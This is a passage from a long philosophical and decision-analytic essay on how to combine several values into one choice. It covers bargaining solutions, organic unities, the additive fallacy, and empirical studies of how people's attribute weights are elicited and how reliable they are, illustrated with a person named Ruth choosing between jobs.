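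Garrabrant accepts that geometric rationality violates the independence axiom, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixing two lotteries with a third. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston more strongly. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. The gains in this table are made up to fit that story, with California worth 2 to Alice and 20 to Bob.

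| Plan | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 17.2 | 34.4 |

They choose Boston when there is no chance of the job, but when there is a chance, they plan on Atlanta if it falls through, because Bob already expects to do so well. Adding the same chance of California to both plans reverses their preference.

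This seems to let a stranger take their money. Once Bob has failed to get the job, the stranger could charge them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, although they could have planned on Boston for nothing. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they are still following the plan that was fair when they made it. So the couple have to honour an earlier plan, as Ruth did in Nisan's reply, whereas a person who has adopted fixed weights can forget her plans and work out the same choice again.

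*unpacking geometric rationality*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, endorses the couple's behaviour as wise but leaves several problems open. The couple must remember which plan they are carrying out, and discovering a new option can reverse their preference between two old ones. It is unclear what happens with three or more parties if some want to cooperate without the rest.

Garrabrant thinks individuals can reasonably treat their own preferences in this way. In one of his examples, two-thirds of a person wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. There are five kinds of world, in which an hour of effort does one to five times as much good. If the two parts bargain over the whole plan, the person plays games all the time in the two worlds where effort achieves least and never in the other three. Garrabrant finds this unfair to the desire to play, because in each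 world the person wants to play in that world. He therefore treats the desire as five parties, one for each world. The person then spends a fifth of the time on games in the world where effort achieves most.

Ruth can answer Nisan in the same way. Suppose she counts "income if the first employer calls" and "income if the second employer calls" as separate values, and does the same for family time. Maximizing the product of the four gains then gives her original choices, (5, 5) and (5, 2.5). Nisan's plan is no longer a Pareto improvement, because it takes income away in one case to add it in the other. Whether her original procedure was wasteful depends on whether income in one case can make up for its absence in another. It seems harder to deny that it can for Ruth's salary than for fairness between a husband and wife. Counting each case as a separate value also protects almost any choice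 from criticism.

### What happens if there is no deal?

All of these bargains depend on the disagreement point. Suppose Ruth's present job already scores 4 on income and 0 on family time. With the second employer, Nash's rule now gives her (7, 1.5) instead of (5, 2.5). She gets more income because she would still score 4 on income if the deal failed.

Two people can bargain in this way because either of them can walk away. In one commenter's example, two friends pool their money for a lottery ticket. The first friend gains 0.025 from ticket A and 0.005 from ticket B, and the second gains 0.24 and 0.86. If these are the only tickets, A has the larger product of gains, 0.0060 against 0.0043, so the first friend gets his way although he hardly cares. He loses this advantage if a third ticket offers a prize he badly wants. It is hard to see why Ruth's income should get more because she would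 hardly miss the extra.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face this problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. The bargaining parties are the moral theories a person finds credible, and each theory's gain is raised to the power of her confidence in it. They point out that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider setting the disagreement point at the worst available result for each theory, at a lottery that picks each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to her confidence in that theory, or at something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. With two theories, two options and the worst results as the disagreement point, bargaining produces that same lottery, so a person who is 51% confident in one theory would have a 49% chance of acting on the other.

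In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the rival approach, which maximises a probability-weighted sum of the theories' verdicts. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* (2024) leaves open which of the two is better.

Bargaining theorists also disagree about how much the unchosen options should affect the choice. Nash required the choice to stay the same when options nobody would have chosen are removed. The rival Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so removing an unchosen option can change the choice. This rule picks the same two packages for Ruth. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family of rules between the two, which maximise a weighted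 product of normalised utilities and determine the weights as part of the optimisation. A person who adopted one of these rules still couldn't carry her weights from one set of options to the next.

### Parties who disagree about the facts

Weights can also shift because the parties hold different beliefs. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate it in *Servant of Many Masters* with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

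If the robot always halves the cake, each person expects 20. If it gives Alice the whole of a red cake and Bob the whole of a green one, each expects 27, because each thinks the cake is probably the colour that gives them all of it. No fixed weights produce this second policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Above two-thirds it favours Alice, and below one-third it favours Bob. At exactly one-third or two-thirds there are ties, but no way of breaking them gives both people 27.

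The solution is to multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets all the cake. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the sum of the parties' expected utilities, weighted in this way, at every step, using each party's own beliefs to estimate that party's expected utility. The calculation resembles updating a probability, but it settles a bet between the parties. If the parties have the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the weights stay fixed relative to each other, as Harsanyi's do.

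The result does not supply the starting weights, and it gives Ruth little reason to change hers, because her concerns for income and family draw on the same beliefs. But if her ambition came with 90% confidence that the start-up will succeed, and her worry about her family with 90% confidence that it will fail, a bet between them would make her choices follow her ambition if the firm did well and her worry if it did badly. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two people can be in that position, but Ruth would do better to settle on one estimate of the start-up's chances before she weighs her concerns.

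## Can the rule for combining values be one of the person's own values?

Suppose Ruth prefers a job that is decent on both salary and family time to one that is excellent on one and terrible on the other, and no curved scale for either can explain this. The LessWrong commenter would say that her rule has a bug or that her list is missing an item. Some philosophers would say that she has made no mistake, because goods can be worth more or less together than they are separately.

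### Wholes and their parts

G. E. Moore gave the classic statement of this view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). A whole is an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little value, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is very good. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives more everyday examples. A football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant players who don't work together, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

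The everyday examples are weaker than Moore's, which is about things that are supposed to be good in themselves. We want good players in order to win and good ingredients in order to enjoy the meal, so Keeney would say that the list contains means.

Thomas Hurka distinguished two readings of Moore's principle in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998). On the holistic reading, which was Moore's own, the parts keep their value inside the whole, and the combination has some further value. On the conditional reading, the parts change in value when combined. Hurka thought each reading suits some cases better than the other.

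Suppose Ruth's utility is 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂, where u₁ is her utility for income and u₂ her utility for family time. On the holistic reading, the best salary is always worth 0.3, and combining it with family time is worth up to 0.4 more. On the conditional reading, the best salary is worth 0.3 + 0.4u₂, so its own value rises with her family time. Both readings give every job the same total, so we could not tell from her choices which one is right.

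The holistic reading is compatible with the weighted sum because it adds the value of the combination to the values of the two things combined. Only the conditional reading implies that a thing's own contribution isn't fixed.

### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels did this in 1975 with two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already drowning and stands by and watches. Jones seems to behave as badly as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

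Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this style of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the argument assumes that a factor with any moral relevance must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traced this to a deeper assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions. If factors can interact, the distinction between killing and letting die might not matter when both men are murderous but still matter in other cases.

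An analyst could make the same mistake with Ruth. Suppose she multiplies her scores for income and family time, and the analyst shows her two jobs that both score 0 for family time. One scores 90 for income and the other 40. Both products are 0, so she is indifferent between the jobs, and the analyst concludes that she doesn't care about money. But if both jobs had scored 60 for family time, the products would have been 5,400 and 2,400, and she would have preferred the job with the higher income.

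Kagan's objection shows that the argument needs an extra premise, but not that the premise is false. Some apparent interactions between values involve only one value. Wedgwood's *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem* discusses an example from Shyam Nair. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat easier to bear. Wedgwood answers that only one value is at stake, which is how onerous the run would be. Heat and rain jointly determine the score on that value, so we should not add them.

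Wedgwood uses a theorem modelled on Harsanyi's to argue that the values behind our reasons combine by addition. He also describes three ways his theory could accommodate the view that reasons interact, without endorsing any of them. The facts may determine the score on each value in a complicated way. A value may not count in some situations, as family loyalty perhaps shouldn't when someone is awarding government contracts. And the weights may depend on which options are available and which values are at stake.

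With the last of these, Ruth would lose most of what she wanted from a weighted sum, because her weights would again change with the jobs on offer.

### A larger value that contains the others

If values don't simply add up, something else has to determine how much each one counts. The philosopher Chang argued in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* (2004) that when two values conflict, a more comprehensive value that includes both can do this. Suppose a philosophy department is choosing between an original candidate and a clear one. Originality and clarity are both parts of philosophical talent, and someone who understands philosophical talent knows that a little extra clarity doesn't make up for a lack of originality.

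Many conflicts seem to have no such value above them, at least none with a name. Chang argues that one exists anyway, because we find some comparisons easy. For example, saving a stranger from agony matters more than a trivial pleasure of one's own, and it is hard to see how that could be true if the two could not be compared in any respect.

For Ruth, the larger value might be a good working life. Income, family time and useful work are parts of it, and how well they fit together may also affect how good that life is. A liking for balance would then belong to her idea of a good working life, so she would not have to list it as a fourth concern.

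Wedgwood similarly treats how much reason there is for an action, all things considered, as itself a value. But he thinks the weights come from the agent's practical reason. There may be a single correct set of weights or a range of permissible ones.

The weakness of Chang's proposal is that Ruth learns very little from the easy comparisons. She can be sure that an extra £40,000 a year matters more than an extra minute a week at home, but that is true on almost any weights. To choose between the bank and the hospital, she needs to know how much family time a good working life includes, and she can't work that out just by naming the larger value.

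### Valuing a way of combining

In *Aggregating Personal Value*, Frugé argues that how a person's goods combine depends on the person. He distinguishes *partial wellbeing*, which is the good or bad someone gets from particular things such as a pleasure or a failure, from *aggregate wellbeing*, which is how well a moment, a morning or a life goes for her overall. Subjectivists about wellbeing hold that a thing is good for someone because she values it. Frugé thinks they should also hold that her goods combine in a certain way because she values that way of combining them.

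Most of Frugé's opponents assume that one way of combining the goods and bads in a life is right for everyone, though they disagree about which. Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley think the overall value of a life is the sum of the goods and bads in it. Michael Slote gives more weight to what happens in the prime of life. Frances Kamm and Joshua Glasgow think any decline makes a life worse, and John Broome suggests that evenness may matter. David Velleman denies that wellbeing ever aggregates in this way. On Frugé's view, two people could have the same ups and downs and still have lives of different overall value, because one cares about steady improvement and the other about the total.

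One of Frugé's arguments begins with a sip of coffee that is worth +7 for its taste and −5 because it burns the tongue. Liking the taste and disliking the burn are two separate attitudes, and neither seems to determine how the 5 counts against the 7. *Combining Good and Bad* presents the puzzle that the good and the bad cancel out in the overall value, yet the taste remains as good as it was and the burn as bad. Frugé concludes that overall value is a different kind of value from partial value. A subjectivist therefore needs a further attitude to explain overall value.

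This argument is not decisive. If someone's attitudes already put the taste at +7 and the burn at −5 on the same scale, they may also determine that she would accept the burn to get the taste, so no further attitude may be needed. Frugé's argument from *resonance* is better. Subjectivists say that nothing can be good for a person if it leaves her unmoved. Someone who cares most about her life improving over time may be just as unmoved by a total that ignores the order in which things happened.

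Frugé argues that attitudes to aggregation are more common than they might seem, and mostly implicit, as when a person with a troubled childhood cares that things keep improving. He tests for such an attitude by asking whether changing it would change the value of any particular thing. Suppose Ruth stops caring about balance. If her salary and her evenings at home are each worth as much to her as before, and only her ranking of lopsided jobs changes, her attitude was about how to combine values.

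On this view, the LessWrong commenter's charge can be reversed. A weighted sum is right for someone who values adding things up. If Ruth doesn't, making her adopt one would add a value she does not hold, whereas the non-linear rule expresses what she cares about.

Frugé's argument will persuade only subjectivists, and it is about a person's wellbeing, whereas Ruth also cares whether her work is useful to others. It also doesn't solve the problem that Harsanyi's theorem identifies, since a non-linear rule may still lead her to choose a gamble with a lower expected score on every subvalue than an alternative.

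### Is the weighted sum neutral?

The reversed charge is fair only if adding up is itself a substantive preference, which it seems to be. With weights of 0.5 on income and 0.3 on family time, Ruth should accept £1,500 for an hour at home whether she has 30 hours or only 11. Enough extra income at that rate can make up for any loss of family time. Scoring family time on a curve can make the last few hours more valuable, but what an hour adds to her utility still can't depend on her salary. With equal weights, a job scoring (100, 0) ties with one scoring (50, 50), and being indifferent between them is as definite an attitude as preferring the balanced one. Adding up also requires her not to care which goods come together.

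A set of reasonable-sounding conditions on combining values doesn't single out the sum either. In *Value*, Leinster (2017) states seven conditions on how the value of a whole depends on the values and relative sizes of its parts. One is that raising the value of a part never lowers the value of the whole. Another is that valuing the planet country by country gives the same answer as valuing each continent first and then combining the continents. Exactly one family of rules satisfies all seven, and its members differ only in a single number, q. For two parts of equal size with values x and y, the rule is x + y when q is 0 and 2√(xy) when q is 1. As q increases without limit, the result approaches twice the smaller value.

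| Job (income, family time) | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (90, 20) | 110 | 85 | 40 |
| Hospital (40, 60) | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| Council (30, 50) | 80 | 77 | 60 |

Only the plain sum puts the bank first. Leinster was writing about biodiversity, and his conditions assume that the parts share a unit and a meaningful zero, which Ruth's scores don't. But his conditions show that someone can accept a good deal about how parts contribute to a whole without having to add them. Harsanyi's conditions on lotteries give the sum its special status, but they can't serve as a neutral argument for it here because, applied to Ruth, they already rule out caring about combinations.

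jimrandomh (2011), in *Value Stability and Aggregation*, had a different reason to distrust addition. The post imagines an agent that adds up everyone's happiness and then meets Robert Nozick's utility monster, a creature that enjoys eating people so much that its pleasure outweighs their suffering. If we split our values into parts and add the parts up, one part that goes wrong can overpower all the others. The post suggests looking for rules that limit the damage. An agent might, for instance, add up scores within a normal range, and switch to another rule or ask a human for clarification outside it.

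Ruth would face a small version of this problem if the bank's advertisement misprinted the £75,000 salary as £750,000. If her income scale continued beyond 100, the job would score 1,440 for income, and no shortage of family time could offset that.

Some commenters blamed the agent's values. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that feeding the monster is undesirable by our preferences but not by the agent's, and another commenter thought the real problem was that the agent's weights differ from ours. Will_Sawin replied that if the parts are expected utilities, any rule except linear weighting will conflict with them over which lotteries are best. jimrandomh agreed that this was a problem but thought it was smaller than letting a broken part take over.

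Will_Sawin then suggested estimating how wrong each calculated score is likely to be. Small scores could stay roughly the same, while very large ones would shrink towards zero because they are more likely to be errors. That seems the right response to the misprint. Ruth should doubt the advertisement, and she can do so without changing how she combines her values. The criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust extreme scores, but little reason to stop adding.

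Some AI researchers deliberately choose a non-linear rule. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) did so in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. They wanted no single objective to dominate the others, partly because they saw no precise exchange rate between different moral values. One of their rules transforms each objective's score with a concave curve before adding the scores together, so that a gain of 5 counts as about 1.8 and a loss of 5 as about −147. They applied the curve to the total reward the system expected from an action, so the result is not a weighted sum of expected scores. In a simple simulated task with breakable bottles, a system using this rule learned faster than one using an earlier threshold-based method.

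### Putting balance on the list

A defender of the weighted sum can accept everything Ruth says about balance and count balance as another subvalue. Schwarz recommends this approach in general in *Is value additive?*. He likes cycling and music, but not together, because then he can't focus on either. So he also values focus. Kant reportedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one. Schwarz explains this by saying that Kant also valued people getting what they deserve.

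He treats additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value rather than a discovery about what is valuable. It rests on the requirement that replacing one component of an outcome with another should always change the overall value in the same direction, whatever the other components are. If the direction varies, we haven't identified all the relevant components.

Deriving a sum from this requirement takes further technical assumptions. One is roughly that if two outcomes differ in a single component, and a third outcome lies between them in value, then setting that component to some level would give an outcome equal in value to the third. A commenter pointed out that this could fail in Kant's case. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, the possible values might fall into two groups with a gap between them. Schwarz agreed that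 the assumption might fail but was unsure how serious that would be.

Schwarz's focus example is more convincing than his desert example. He could be more or less focused while still cycling to music, so he can check whether focus explains his dislike. But on his account, desert depends entirely on how virtue and happiness are matched, so we can't hold those two fixed and vary desert to see whether it matters.

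Brown's work shows that making a ranking additive can take very little. He gives the four combinations in Kant's case the values 6 (virtuous and happy), 4 (virtuous and unhappy), 2 (vicious and unhappy) and 0 (vicious and happy). His general formula then produces parts that add up to these totals.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
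| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |

The last three parts are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their values sum to 6. The first three are true of a vicious, happy person, and their values sum to 0. But it would be odd to care about any of these parts for its own sake. Brown concludes that additivity is significant only when at least some of the parts can exist on their own. If a painting is good because its two halves contrast, we can look at each half separately, see no contrast, and conclude that the painting's value is not the sum of the halves' values. But nothing can be merely "not both vicious and happy" without also being in some more definite condition. Likewise, Ruth can't have balance without having a particular income and a particular amount of family time.

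Listing balance might also seem to start a regress, if its weight could only come from yet another value. It doesn't, because Ruth's ordinary trade-offs are enough to fix the weight. Suppose she values an hour at home at £3,750 when her income score is the higher of the two, and at £1,667 when her family-time score is higher. A point of family time is then worth 1.5 points of income in the first case and two-thirds of a point in the second. If x is her income score and y her family-time score, both rates follow from

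0.5x + 0.5y − 0.1|x − y|

As with the lowest-score rule, an analyst could list "income in excess of family time" instead of the gap. The weights would then be 0.6 on income, 0.4 on family time and −0.2 on the excess, and every job would get the same total as before. The weight on balance is therefore no harder to explain than the others. But whether Ruth weights income and family time equally now depends on how the analyst describes the new item, and to that extent listing balance only renames her preference.

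Ted Sider and Chris Heathwood independently put a version of the listing proposal to Frugé, arguing that someone who values the shape of her life just has one more good to add to the rest. Frugé replies that this leads to a paradox. Suppose a person values an even life, and hers has been perfectly even so far. She gets a bonus of 2 today. But the bonus makes today better than the days before it, so her life is no longer even and she loses the bonus. Losing it makes her life even again, so she gets the bonus back, and so on without end.

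The defender can avoid this problem by specifying that evenness concerns only the other goods. Ruth's formula already does this, since |x − y| refers only to income and family time. But the defender then concedes part of Frugé's point, because if balance were just one more good, there would be no obvious reason to leave it out when checking whether Ruth's goods are balanced.

Frugé also has to stop a regress. People's attitudes to aggregation change, so he needs a function that takes their past and present attitudes and gives the rule that now applies to them. He says that they need not value that function as well, since otherwise the regress would never end. The defender of the sum is in the same position. However many items Ruth lists, she still has to combine them, and putting "add these up" on the list would only give her another item to combine.

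If Ruth's list of concerns stays fixed, then, we can't tell from her choices whether balance is one of her subvalues or part of her way of combining them. We might be able to tell if she gained a new concern. Suppose she develops a bad back and starts to care about how each job would affect her health. If balance between income and family time was just a fourth item on her list, a job that is good for both but terrible for her back should be marked down only for its effect on her health. If she also marks it down for being lopsided, without anyone suggesting it, that would be evidence that she values balance as a way of combining whatever she cares about.

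## How are a person's weights elicited, and how far can the answers be trusted?

An analyst who wants to rank Ruth's jobs needs numbers from her, whether balance is one of her values or her way of combining them. The LessWrong commenter thought these numbers were hard to get because of human psychology. Decision analysts have worked on the problem since the 1970s, and they have several methods that give the same results in theory but often give different ones in practice.

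### Making the list

All the methods start from a list of what the person cares about. *Value-Focused Thinking* suggests prompts for making the list. The analyst can ask Ruth what she would wish for if nothing constrained her, what makes a job especially good or bad, what is wrong with her present job, and what other people affected by her choice would care about. If several people are deciding together, each should write a list before hearing anyone else's. The analyst then asks why each item matters, to separate ends from means. Even with care, people leave things out, as the business students did in the studies by Bond and colleagues.

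Each item also needs a measure, and the choice of measure can settle a trade-off before anyone discusses weights. Keeney gives the example of reducing loss of life. If the measure is the number of deaths, a ten-year-old's death counts the same as an eighty-year-old's. If it is expected years of life lost, the child's death counts as 66 years and the older person's as 6, which makes preventing the child's death eleven times as important.

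### Swing weighting

Suppose Ruth's list contains only salary and commuting time. She hates trains, so she values a shorter commute for its own sake, not only because it gets her home earlier. The salaries on offer run from £30,000 to £60,000 and the commutes from 60 minutes to 10.

In *swing weighting*, the analyst asks her to imagine a job with the worst level of everything, here £30,000 and a 60-minute commute, and to say which one she would improve to its best level if she could improve only one. She picks salary, and the analyst gives that improvement 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points she would give to cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 10, and she says 50. Each weight is the improvement's share of the total points, so salary gets 100/150, or 2/3, and commuting gets 1/3.

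These weights imply an exchange rate between money and time. If every pound counts equally across the range, and so does every minute, then £30,000 is worth 100 points and 50 minutes are worth 50 points. A minute is therefore worth one point, or £300 a year.

Now suppose the worst-paid offers disappear, so salaries run only from £45,000 to £60,000, but Ruth's preferences stay the same. Since value is linear in salary, the new salary swing is worth half as much as the old one, or 50 points. The commuting swing is also worth 50 points, so the weights should become 1/2 and 1/2, even though a minute of commuting is still worth £300 to her.

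If she repeated her old weights because salary still feels twice as important, a minute would be worth only £150. This could change her choice. Say one job pays £60,000 with a 60-minute commute and another pays £48,000 with a 10-minute commute. At £300 a minute, saving 50 minutes is worth £15,000, more than the £12,000 she would lose in salary, so she should take the second job. At £150 a minute, it is worth only £7,500, and she would take the first.

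The statement "salary matters twice as much as commuting" therefore means nothing without the ranges. Keeney makes a similar point about public safety, where it is meaningful to say that one fewer casualty is as desirable as saving five million dollars, but not that reducing casualties is five times as important as reducing costs.

### Trade-offs, prices and choices

*Trade-off questions* don't use points. Ruth compares two imaginary jobs. The first pays £30,000 and has a 10-minute commute. The second has a 60-minute commute, and she names the salary that would make it as good as the first. She says £45,000, which is halfway up the original salary range. Half the salary swing is therefore worth as much as the whole commuting swing, so the weights are again 2/3 for salary and 1/3 for commuting. With more values, the analyst first finds out which swing she cares about most, then asks a question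 like this to compare it with each of the others. For n values, n − 1 answers are enough, because the weights must also add up to 1.

Unlike swing weighting, this method depends on the shape of the salary scale. If Ruth's scale is curved and £45,000 scores 0.6 rather than 0.5, the same answer gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Any mistake in the curve leads to a mistake in the weights, and Smith and Dyer showed how easily people misread the questions used to determine the curve. Ruth may also be unable to name a salary. Keeney treats difficulty with trade-offs as a sign that at least one objective is poorly defined.

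*Pricing out* measures everything in money. The analyst asks how much salary Ruth would give up to cut her commute from 60 minutes to 10. If she says £15,000, which is half of the £30,000 salary range, then on a linear scale the weights are again 2/3 for salary and 1/3 for the commute. The analyst can price usefulness the same way. But, as with the doctor's choice of city, this works only if her price is the same at every salary.

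In *choice experiments*, Ruth chooses between pairs of complete jobs without having to state a weight or a price, and the analyst works out which weights fit her choices. Suppose she takes £50,000 with a 10-minute commute over £60,000 with a 50-minute commute. Saving 40 minutes is then worth more than £10,000 to her, or over £250 a minute. If she also turns down £46,000 with the short commute in favour of the £60,000 job, saving 40 minutes is worth less than £14,000, or under £350 a minute. Further choices narrow the range. People don't choose with perfect consistency, so analysts fit a statistical model to many choices to estimate a utility for each level of each attribute. The difference in utility between an attribute's best and worst levels serves as its weight.

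In one variant, adaptive conjoint analysis, people rate how strongly they prefer one option to the other. The computer uses their earlier answers to pick pairs that should be almost equally attractive, since comparing those pairs gives the most information about their weights.

A perfectly consistent Ruth would get the same weights from all four methods. Real people don't.

### Weights that hardly move

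The salary example shows how much weights should change when a range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. Their index of adjustment is 0 if the weights don't change and 1 if they change as much as they should. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports their results as ranging from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The adjustments were closer to the correct size when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios themselves.

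Fischer, who had earlier studied the students and their 27 job offers, compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people simply rated how important each attribute was, 0.62 for swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. According to Fischer, people take account of the range to the extent that a question makes them compare an amount of one thing with an amount of another. Trade-off questions require this comparison, while a question like "How important is salary?" involves no amounts.

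People who ignore the range may be answering a different question. Monat mentions a study of pollution control by Stewart and Ely, who suspected that their participants' weights expressed general attitudes rather than particular trade-offs. He also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. The range had an effect in only one, which used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that were deliberately unfamiliar to the participants. With familiar things like salaries, people may already have a typical range in mind and ignore the one they are given.

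Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on the intuitive range people had in mind were no better than the others. This suggests that the explanation is incomplete, and that analysts can't fix the problem just by asking people for that range.

The error can change which option wins even with the better methods. In Monat's example, a buyer compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and puts a weight of 0.7 on price. The most expensive car has the best fuel economy, performance and style. If the analyst scores price so that the $200 gap spans the whole scale, and leaves the weight at 0.7, the cheapest car wins easily. Fully adjusting the weight for the narrow gap would reduce it to about 0.18, and the most expensive car would win. With an index of 0.62, the figure Fischer found for swing weighting, Monat calculates a weight of 0.507 for price, and the cheapest car still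 wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

The example is deliberately extreme, with one dominant attribute on which the options barely differ. Monat accepts that in many decisions the error does not change the result.

### Objectives that gain weight when divided

Suppose Ruth's weight on family time is 0.3 and the analyst splits family time into two items, evenings and weekends. The new weights should add up to 0.3, because she cares about the same hours as before.

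Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether describing an objective in more detail changes the weight people give it. Everyone weighted the same three objectives, but the researchers described them with three, four, five or six attributes in total. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened with several methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

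This effect is a problem for anyone who answers the hidden-value argument by adding items to the list. Each new item may be a real concern, but adding it may also shift weight towards whichever part of Ruth's life the analyst has described in the most detail.

### Five methods and one person

The best test of whether the methods agree is close to Ruth's case. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (1997, published in a journal in 2001), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked 407 people, mostly students, to name three jobs or careers they might realistically choose. They picked two to five attributes that mattered to them, rated the jobs, and then weighted the attributes by five methods in random order.

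Two of the methods were swing weighting and trade-off questions. In the third, people gave each attribute any number they liked. In the fourth, SMART, they gave the least important attribute 10 points and scored the others upwards from there. In the fifth, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, they compared attributes two at a time and said which was more important and by how much, using phrases such as "strongly more important" that stand for numbers from 1 to 9.

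All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants and gave the same complete ranking for 56%. Pairs of methods that did not include the Analytic Hierarchy Process agreed on the best job for 80% to 86% of participants.

These figures probably make the methods look better than they are, because some participants must have had one clearly best job that would have come first under any sensible weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also calculated weights using only the order in which people had ranked their attributes. The best job under these weights matched the best job under the same four methods 76% to 78% of the time. So the numbers that people supplied added rather little to their rankings.

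In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. People weighting two attributes might say 100 and 80, and people weighting three might say 100, 80 and 50, which suggests that they were ranking the attributes rather than judging how much each one mattered.

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which converts phrases about importance into numbers, provided a test of this. "Strongly more important" stood for 5 for some participants and 2.33 for others. The two groups used each phrase about as often as each other. As a result, the most important attribute was on average nearly four times as important as the second on the first scale, but only a little over twice as important on the other. With the remaining methods it was between 1.2 and 1.8 times as important. If Ruth used this method, her rate of exchange would depend partly on the numbers assigned to the phrases, which she had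 paid no attention to.

Trade-off questions accounted for ranges best, but they had other problems. Of 373 people, 35 gave an answer that implied zero weight for an attribute they had chosen as important. One person's answer implied that a job with the highest salary and the worst career prospects was no better than a job with the lowest salary and the same prospects. Another 36 people were perfectly consistent, but they all treated every attribute as equally important. Answers also became less consistent as the number of attributes rose.

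Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had compared pricing out, which was not among the five methods, with three others by asking 200 people to weight the considerations in choosing a site for nuclear waste. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method. Ruth would probably find it easier to put a price on a train journey than on a radioactive waste site, but the result is a reason not to assume that money is the natural unit for every value.

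### Attempts to correct the answers

The newest experiment on correcting weights concerns trade-off questions. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) suspected that people start from the worst level in the question and don't move far enough from it. For example, Ruth might start at £30,000 and stop at £42,000 when the right answer was £45,000. Her weight on commuting would then be 0.29 instead of 0.33, and a minute of commuting would be worth £240.

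With three values, the direction of the error depends on which value the analyst uses for comparison. If the analyst asks how much of the most important value would make up for each of the others, people who stop short give the middle value too little weight. If the analyst asks how much of each other value would make up for the least important one, people who stop short give the middle value too much weight. The researchers asked 336 people both kinds of question about choosing an apartment by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops, then calculated the weights that best fitted both sets of answers.

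| Value used for comparison | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The weights shifted in the predicted directions. The average differences were modest, but one participant's middle weight differed by 0.66 between the two procedures.

The experiment is better evidence that the bias exists than that combining the answers corrects it. The combined weights are necessarily a compromise, because they are calculated to fit both sets of answers. This compromise depends less on the starting point, but nobody knows the participants' true weights, so it isn't necessarily closer to what they want. The questions are also hard. Of the 440 people recruited, 104 didn't finish or gave unusable answers.

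Monat's remedy for the range problem is to set the scale independently of the options. A buyer comparing televisions priced between $5,050 and $5,200 could score $4,000 as 10 and $6,000 as 0. The $150 difference then produces only a small difference in score, and the buyer can keep the same weight on price when the shortlist changes. This suits people who think about importance in general terms, but they still have to understand that the weight applies to the whole $2,000 range.

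Asking for swing weights over the fixed scale would ensure that. Monat objects that this would count the range twice, but the larger swing weight on a longer scale exactly offsets the fewer points each dollar is worth. Using a fixed scale and swing weights together seems better than using either alone.

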